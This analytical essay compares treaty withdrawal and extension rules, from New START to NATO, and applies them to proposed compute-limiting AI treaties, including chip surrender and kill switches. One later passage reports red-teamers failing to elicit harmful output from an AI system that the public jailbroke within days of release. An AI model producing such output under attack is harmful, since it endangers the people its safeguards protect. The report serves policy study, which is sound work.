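Governments seldom withdraw from treaties, which suggests that leaving has disadvantages. In his 2005 article, Helfer counts 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5 percent) had lost a member through withdrawal. Among treaties concluded in the first five years after the war, the share was 14 percent.

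These figures have more than one explanation. Most governments probably stay because a treaty suits them or requires little of them. The count also combines major exits with routine ones, such as withdrawals from obsolete treaties. And withdrawal is more common than it looks. From 1975, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days on average, and governments end bilateral treaties much more often.

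Governments also use withdrawal to bargain, which they would be unlikely to do if leaving always hurt them badly. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s to press for changes, and later rejoined both. It also gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, then took the notice back after obtaining the changes it wanted.

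A more direct test is what states do when they can either withdraw or refuse an extension. In 1999 Azerbaijan, Georgia and Uzbekistan let their membership in the Collective Security Treaty expire, although they could have withdrawn earlier on six months' notice. The United States let New START lapse in February 2026 and declined to extend the USMCA that July, although it could have withdrawn from either. This suggests that states find it easier to refuse an extension than to withdraw.

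However, the United States may have stayed in New START because it had little to gain by leaving early, so even a small drawback would have been enough to deter it. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the treaty had just over a year to run. If he had given notice on his first day, the United States would have been free of the treaty in April 2025, about nine months early. It could have used those months to load extra warheads on bombers, but work on the submarines' closed missile tubes was not due to begin until March 2026, after the treaty expired.

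The USMCA is weaker evidence still, because refusing to extend it left American companies with duty-free trade until 2036, while withdrawing would have ended that trade within six months. Washington wanted better terms and could seek them without losing the agreement. Its choice shows that it valued the agreement, but it doesn't show how much extra blame a withdrawal would have brought.

The Trump administration also gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and the WHO in its first week back in office, and in January 2026 it listed dozens more organizations that the United States would leave. The political consequences of withdrawal cannot have been very serious for that government. They may still be serious for a government with a narrow majority, or one that depends on the other parties for its defense.

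Refusing to renew a treaty can also give opponents less time to respond than withdrawing from it. A notice of withdrawal starts a period in which allies, courts and voters can press the government to reverse its decision, as the United States did under Biden when it stayed in the WHO. A refusal to renew can take effect on the expiry date with no formal announcement beforehand.

Yet a lapse can be harder to undo than a withdrawal. When one state withdraws from a treaty with many parties, a later government may be able to rejoin, though Brookings' *Congress's control over treaties* notes that lawyers debate whether an American president can do so without new approval from Congress. If the treaty has lapsed for everyone, the parties would have to negotiate a new one.

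### Who decides within a government

The American Constitution gives the Senate a vote on joining treaties, but it "is silent as to how treaties may be terminated", according to a report that the Federation of American Scientists (2017) quotes. Presidents have withdrawn on their own authority. In the best-known dispute, President Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan by giving a year's notice. *Treaty Exit in the United States* (2017) recounts that members of Congress sued, won in the district court and lost on appeal. The Supreme Court then disposed of the case without deciding who was right. In 2002, a court dismissed another suit by members of Congress, this one over the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

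The Justice Department has claimed a broader presidential power over treaty withdrawal than practice requires. When Congress imposed a waiting period before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over other parties' territory, the department concluded that this interfered with the president's "exclusive authority" over treaties and diplomacy, Lawfare reports. The 2018 restatement of American foreign relations law, an influential summary by legal scholars, supports a narrower power to withdraw if international law permits the exit and Congress has not already limited that power. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that presidents have no general power to withdraw, and that a court today could decide the question.

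A U.S. law of December 2023 forbids the president to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Sokol (2026), in *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*, a Congressional Research Service report, finds that it appears to be the first law to bar a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. If a president defied it, a court might uphold the withdrawal only if the Constitution gave the president exclusive power to withdraw, and judges treat such claims with caution. Someone would first need standing to sue, and the report notes that members of Congress have often failed to show it.

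A South African court was firmer. When the government gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, the court found the notice unconstitutional and ordered the government to revoke it, according to the University of Michigan Law School.

For the United States, the steps compare like this:

| Decision | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Extend within limits that the Senate has already approved | The president |
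| Extend beyond those limits | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting |
| Refuse to extend | Nobody |
| Send a non-renewal notice under automatic rollover | The president |
| Withdraw | The president, unless Congress can forbid it |

Renewal is much harder to secure when a legislature must approve it than when it happens by default. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. Under automatic rollover, the same 34 could not end the treaty, because ending it would require someone to send a notice. Approval becomes harder to secure as the number of parties grows. If five legislatures each have an independent 90 percent chance of approving in time, the chance that all five do is 59 percent.

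The Congressional Research Service (2023) explains that the Senate can attach conditions when it consents to a treaty. These could approve extensions in advance or require a vote before any withdrawal, although a president might dispute the second condition. A ban on withdrawal works best with a treaty that continues by default, because Congress can forbid a president to send a withdrawal notice but would struggle to make a president sign an extension that needs another government's agreement. The extension rule therefore matters more as domestic law makes withdrawal harder.

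Domestic statutes implement trade agreements, which further complicates withdrawal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from Free Trade Agreements* (2016), a president who leaves one can repeal some of the statutory provisions but needs Congress to repeal others, and courts may review the repeals. Declining to extend the USMCA raised none of these problems, which is another reason, besides the political damage of withdrawing, that Washington might have preferred it.

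### Suspension and quiet violation

A state can also stop carrying out a treaty while remaining a party to it. Russia did this openly when it suspended New START in 2023. If the American accusation was right, Russia also did it secretly under the INF Treaty, testing a banned missile while still benefiting from American restraint. No extension rule addresses either method, because the treaty formally stays in force.

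Violation has been a common way for alliances to end. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 bilateral alliances from 1816 to 1989:

| How the alliance ended | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| One side violated it | 34 percent |
| The allies replaced it with a new agreement | 25 percent |
| It reached its scheduled end and the allies did not renew it | 16 percent |
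| An outside power conquered a member | 11 percent |

Violations were about twice as common as endings on schedule. Alliances became more likely to end early when a member's power, political system or external threats changed after it signed, or when it found another ally. Democracies seemed less likely to violate their alliances, and alliances with a fixed term were easier to renegotiate. These results may not apply to arms limits, because an ally often breaks its promise visibly, by staying out of a war, while a government can hide a missile test or a stockpile.

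Stricter exit rules can make violation more attractive. Helfer warns that if leaving is too difficult, states may refuse to join, or may break the treaty when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Other parties can prepare for an open withdrawal because they know when the state's obligations will end, but they get no such notice of cheating. Inspections can reveal cheating, but they often depend on the inspected state's cooperation.

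## What each rule would do to a leading AI state

As of December 2026, governments are discussing guardrails for AI, but no fixed-term treaty in force limits the development of the most advanced systems. The United States and China have both expressed concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026). Brookings argues that the two countries could discuss red lines and restrictions on releasing models only after gradually building trust.

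Researchers have drafted several treaties, though, and each has a rule on how long the limits last and how a state can leave.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by between four and fourteen months, with an average of seven.

Most estimates from 2026 fall within that range. In the spring CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In July another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat top American models in some coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had until then been reassured by estimates of six to twelve months. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four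 months behind and probably six. In late November Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's output).

Seven months is a reasonable working figure for the American lead over China, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes the same gap. But a lead in an open race might not last through a treaty. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. China's capability comes partly from its own chips, researchers and data, and partly from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If the homegrown part is large, China would probably catch up during a slowdown.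 If China depends mostly on copying newer American models, it would have less to copy.

### What the drafts say about duration

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much.

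The MIRI agreement has unlimited duration, so it never needs renewal. A state can leave as follows:

1. It decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests and gives twelve months' notice.
2. During that year it removes all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or disables them permanently, under the supervision of the other parties. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.
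3. After it has left, the others may still take "protective actions" if it moves toward superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes, which the draft treats as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the disarmament step goes beyond what they found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

A related version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The draft has the same exit clause but a different procedure for changing the limits.

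Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, proposes a five-year treaty among NATO's members and China. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions under which the parties could safely raise the limit on training. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Much like New START, the treaty could be extended only by mutual consent and for a limited time. Finke also suggests a variant in which the consent of a designated subset of parties could be enough to move to the next phase, but this applies to loosening the limits, not to extending them.

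Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. If a state outside the treaty bought enough chips to match the leading members and started to build a data center, the members would need time to respond before it was finished. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. This is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements with notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analyzed.

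If no outside state could build frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty. This is a weak precedent, since any power could end that treaty on two years' notice once its minimum term was over.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, also starts with a ban above 10^24 operations. It sets no end date, and a state can withdraw on six months' notice if it names the extraordinary events behind its decision. A new international agency could lift the ban once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build advanced AI safely. But the parties would promise only to negotiate its creation. Until the agency existed, they would review the limits at yearly meetings, for which the draft has no voting rule.

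| Draft | Duration | Notice to withdraw | Who can loosen the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Twelve months, with loss of large chip clusters | The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, by consensus |
| If Anyone Builds It | Unlimited | Twelve months, with loss of large chip clusters | A majority of a fifteen-member council for the numerical limits, every party for the articles |
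| Miotti | Unlimited | Six months | An international agency, once it exists |
| Finke | Five years, then two more by agreement | Four months | The parties, or in a variant a designated subset |

### A leading state at the end of the first term

Suppose an AI treaty enters into force on January 1, 2028, with a first term of five years. It limits the computation any state may use to train a model. The leading state is still seven months ahead and wants to train above the limit from January 1, 2033.

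Most versions in the table also let a state withdraw on six months' notice if it cites extraordinary events, and its withdrawal releases only that state. The long-delay and review versions have no such clause, because a six-month exit like the USMCA's would let the leading state bypass the delay or review. The last row follows the MIRI draft.

| Rule | What the leading state must do | How long it waits after acting | Do the others stay bound? | Cost of leaving |
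|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual consent | Decline to extend | No wait | No, the treaty ends for all | Lowest |
| Designated consent, with the leading state on the list | Decline to extend | No wait | No, the treaty ends for all | Lowest |
| Automatic rollover | Send a non-renewal notice by July 1, 2032 | Six months | Yes | Low: the others know who left, but it gives no reasons |
| Majority extension that binds the outvoted | Withdraw, with reasons | Six months | Yes | Moderate |
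| Unlimited duration | Withdraw, with reasons | Six months | Yes | Moderate |
| Long delay before expiry | Decline to extend | Ten years | Yes, until the treaty ends for all in 2043 | High |
| Review option | Win a majority for an amendment, wait for its ratification to stall, then give notice | At least four years | Yes | High, and it needs allies |
| Unlimited duration with physical measures | Withdraw, with reasons, and give up its large chip clusters | Twelve months, then the time it takes to rebuild | Yes | Highest |

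If the designated parties did not include the leading state, it would be in the same position as under majority extension. The decision could go against it, and it would then have to withdraw.

The fourth column gives the legal position, which might not last long. If the leading state gave notice, its closest rival could do the same the next day and be free of the treaty one day after the leader. The other states would stay bound only if they preferred a treaty without the two strongest states to no treaty.

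### How much warning the others get

The waiting time matters because the leading state knows its own plans before anyone else. It can prepare data centers in private and start training on the day the limits end. Its rivals start preparing when they learn that the treaty will end, or that the leading state will leave.

The leading state's head start is then its existing lead plus any time its rivals still need to prepare when the warning period ends. If rivals need *b* months to get ready and have *w* months of warning, the head start is 7 + (*b* − *w*) months, or 7 months if *w* is at least as long as *b*. Finke gives two plausible values for *b*, four months (the fastest build so far) and twelve months (the fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt data center).

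| Warning | Source of the warning | Head start if rivals need four months | Head start if rivals need twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mutual consent, with a last-minute refusal | 11 months | 19 months |
| Four months | Finke's withdrawal clause | 7 months | 15 months |
| Six months | Miotti's withdrawal clause | 7 months | 13 months |
| Twelve months | MIRI's withdrawal clause, ignoring the loss of chips | 7 months | 7 months |

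A silent refusal could therefore more than double the leading state's advantage. The calculation assumes that rivals already have the chips, need only somewhere to put them, and do nothing until they get the warning. Under a fixed term they would probably be more careful, because they would know when the treaty could end. They might start building a year early in case the leading state refused. That would bring the head start back to seven months, but every party would then spend the treaty's last year getting ready to race. Finke similarly worries that developers who expected the treaty to lapse would use the remaining time to prepare, and that lobbyists could concentrate their efforts around the expiry date.

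Finke's four-month notice period lets members react quickly to a state outside the treaty, while MIRI's twelve-month period protects them from a member that wants to get ahead. The drafters could choose the longer period and still allow a quick reaction, because under general treaty law the parties can waive a notice period at any time if they all agree. They would probably all want to if an outside state were catching up.

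### Does any rule prevent a cheap exit?

No extension rule prevents a cheap exit by itself, because a leading state can take the cheapest way out that remains.

Leaving is easiest when extension requires mutual consent, as the end of New START showed. Finke's proposal has this weakness at the end of year five, and again at the end of year seven if the parties extend it.

Majority extension, automatic rollover and unlimited duration all remove the leading state's veto over renewal but still let it withdraw. They keep an undecided government in the treaty, but in this scenario they delay a government set on leaving by only six months, as with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

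A long delay before expiry has a greater effect on the leading state. If that state refuses to extend in 2033 but the limits still apply until 2043, its seven-month lead will probably have lost most of its value by the time the limits end.

Physical measures are the only ones in the table that reduce what the leading state gains by leaving. Under the MIRI draft, it would leave without its large clusters and would have to replace them. If that took a year, a seven-month lead would become a five-month deficit once any rival resumed training. The rival could apparently resume training without leaving the treaty, because amendments need only the consensus of the Executive Council. After the leading state's exit, the remaining members could raise the limits for themselves and keep their chips.

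The obvious weakness is that the leaving state has to disarm itself. A government that has decided to race could give notice, refuse to hand over its chips, and dare the others to respond. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Military strikes on a nuclear-armed state's data centers would be far more dangerous than strikes on a weaker country's.

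Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, which they left out of their draft:

- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.
- Manufacturers could build new chips so that they stop working unless several states keep renewing their licenses.
- States could put their most important clusters in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left.

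These options are more credible than a promise to disarm because they do not depend on the leaving state's cooperation. But a rival could use a kill switch during an unrelated crisis, and so could a hacker who gained access. Each state would have to trust that nobody could trigger the switch without good reason, and Washington and Beijing do not trust each other that much today. The technology would also need development before anyone could rely on it.

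### Would a leading state join a treaty it cannot leave?

The state a treaty most needs may never join if the treaty is very hard to leave. Finke ranks preserving national sovereignty above verifiability and precedent, because governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects and will want a plausible way out. Finke expects that some would break the treaty rather than comply if they had no such exit and there were no means of shutting down a violator's chips.

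The exit rule is only part of the bargain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends in *AI 2040* that the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that protected a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Easy exit makes this problem worse, because China would be accepting limits while the United States kept its lead and the option to use it.

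Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their agreement would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not yet exist. But they argue that racing is worse, because many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent.

A leading state can also gain from difficult exit, since it binds the rival too. Suppose the treaty is worth 6 to the leading state if it holds, and the state loses 4 if the rival leaves. With easy exit, the rival leaves with a probability of 30 percent, so the treaty is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3. With difficult exit, that probability falls to 5 percent and the value rises to 5.5. But there is also a one-in-five chance that the leading state will want to leave and be unable to. If it loses *C* when trapped, the treaty with difficult exit is worth 5.5 − 0.2*C*.

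The leading state prefers expensive exit if *C* is below 12.5. Between 12.5 and 27.5, it would still join a treaty with expensive exit but would prefer easy exit. Above 27.5, it would refuse to join. If it were so confident of winning a race that it expected no loss from the rival's departure, it would prefer easy exit at any *C* above 7.5. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a state will accept strict exit rules more readily when its lead is small or when it thinks a race would be dangerous even for the winner.

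This objection seems strong against kill switches and treaties without a withdrawal clause, and weaker against a twelve-month notice period. The Outer Space Treaty and the Paris Agreement both require a year's notice, although neither limits anything as valuable to a leading state as frontier AI could be.

A middle course would tighten the exit rules in steps. Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China could begin with joint declarations and information exchanges, then test verification, and only then accept limits. Similarly, the treaty could allow ordinary withdrawal in the first term and add physical measures that make leaving harder once inspectors had shown they could do their job. The difficulty would then come at the end of the first term, when a leading state could refuse the stricter rules. Drafters could have these rules take effect unless a majority voted against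 them, but the leading state would know that when it signed.

### The veto over relaxing the limits

If a treaty continues by default and its parties can change it only by consensus, a single state can keep the limits in place too long by refusing to relax them.

The MIRI draft gives this veto to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues regard it as an advantage because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. But if the limits were no longer needed, one of the two countries might still refuse to relax them because they held the other back more. China, for example, could keep blocking a relaxation until its developers had caught up, or ask for concessions in return for its vote.

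The If Anyone Builds It version has separate rules for amending the treaty's articles and for changing its numerical limits on training. Every party must accept an amendment to the articles, so any small country could block one. If the council recommends the amendment, however, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so an inattentive government cannot hold it up. Changing the training limits takes only a majority of the fifteen-member council, where the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. If all fifteen members voted, the leading state would need seven others to raise the limit.

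A veto over relaxing a treaty gives its holders more bargaining power when the state seeking relaxation would lose more by leaving. If that state is sure that AI has become safe and can withdraw on six months' notice, the others cannot demand much in return for their consent. If it would have to give up its chips to leave, they can demand concessions worth almost as much as the chips. Physical measures therefore prevent excusable withdrawals as effectively as reckless ones.

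Even if drafters avoided the veto by having the limits end automatically once AI is safe, somebody would have to decide when that was. Finke reviews several possible tests and recommends none as sufficient. In one experiment, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. A state that wanted to keep the limits could always point to such a failure. Finke adds that if the treaty required a period without incidents before the limits could be relaxed, such a state could provoke incidents to cause delay.

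The strength of this objection depends on how much worse it is to lift the limits too early than too late. Suppose that lifting them while AI is still dangerous would do 100 units of harm, that a year of unnecessary delay does 2, and that a year's wait would settle whether AI is safe. A government should then wait if it thinks the chance of danger is above 2 percent. People often disagree about the default because they estimate this risk differently. A government that puts the chance at 10 percent will want limits that continue by default, while one that puts it at 1 percent will think the same default delays it needlessly.

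A majority vote with a high threshold seems the best compromise, both for extending the limits and for relaxing them, because no single state could block either decision. But states with no frontier AI industry would then decide much of the policy of the few that have one. Finke's designated subset would reduce this problem, but only if its members are chosen carefully. If it includes both the United States and China, each has a veto again. If the leading state's consent alone is enough, that state can release itself from the limits whenever it likes.

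### When a few months are decisive

AI can change a lot in a few months, whereas treaty notice periods rest on the assumption that little can. According to Epoch AI, its index of frontier capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lead is worth about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one. In a discussion of Kimi K3, thezvi made the same point about the gap with China, writing that it had shrunk when measured in months, "but the months are denser now".

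The lead may matter even more if AI systems take over most AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that this could produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. A state that started this process seven months before anyone else might gain a lead that its rivals could never close.

If so, penalties after exit lose much of their force, because sanctions and a bad reputation take time to hurt. A leading state that expected to be unassailable within a year would hardly worry about trade restrictions that took three years to work. Requirements it has to meet before it is free of the treaty, such as a long notice period or the surrender of its chips, take effect in time. This strengthens the case for MIRI's twelve months' notice over Finke's four, unless the threat comes from outside the treaty.

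Fast progress also weakens physical measures, because they depend on chips being scarce and visible. Better algorithms let developers train the same model with less computation, and eventually with clusters too small or scattered for inspectors to find. MIRI's draft therefore bans research into more efficient training, although Scher and colleagues admit that such a ban is hard to verify. Finke's treaty limits only computation and lets algorithms improve. After five years under it, the leading state would need fewer chips and less time to train a dangerous system than when it signed, so a lapse at the first renewal date would be worse than one at the start.

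A longer notice period would not solve this if the leading state used it to train in secret. The limits still apply to a state that has given notice, but they do little unless inspections continue until the last day. After Russia suspended New START, the United States could still watch missile silos and bombers by satellite, but satellite images do not show what a data center is computing.
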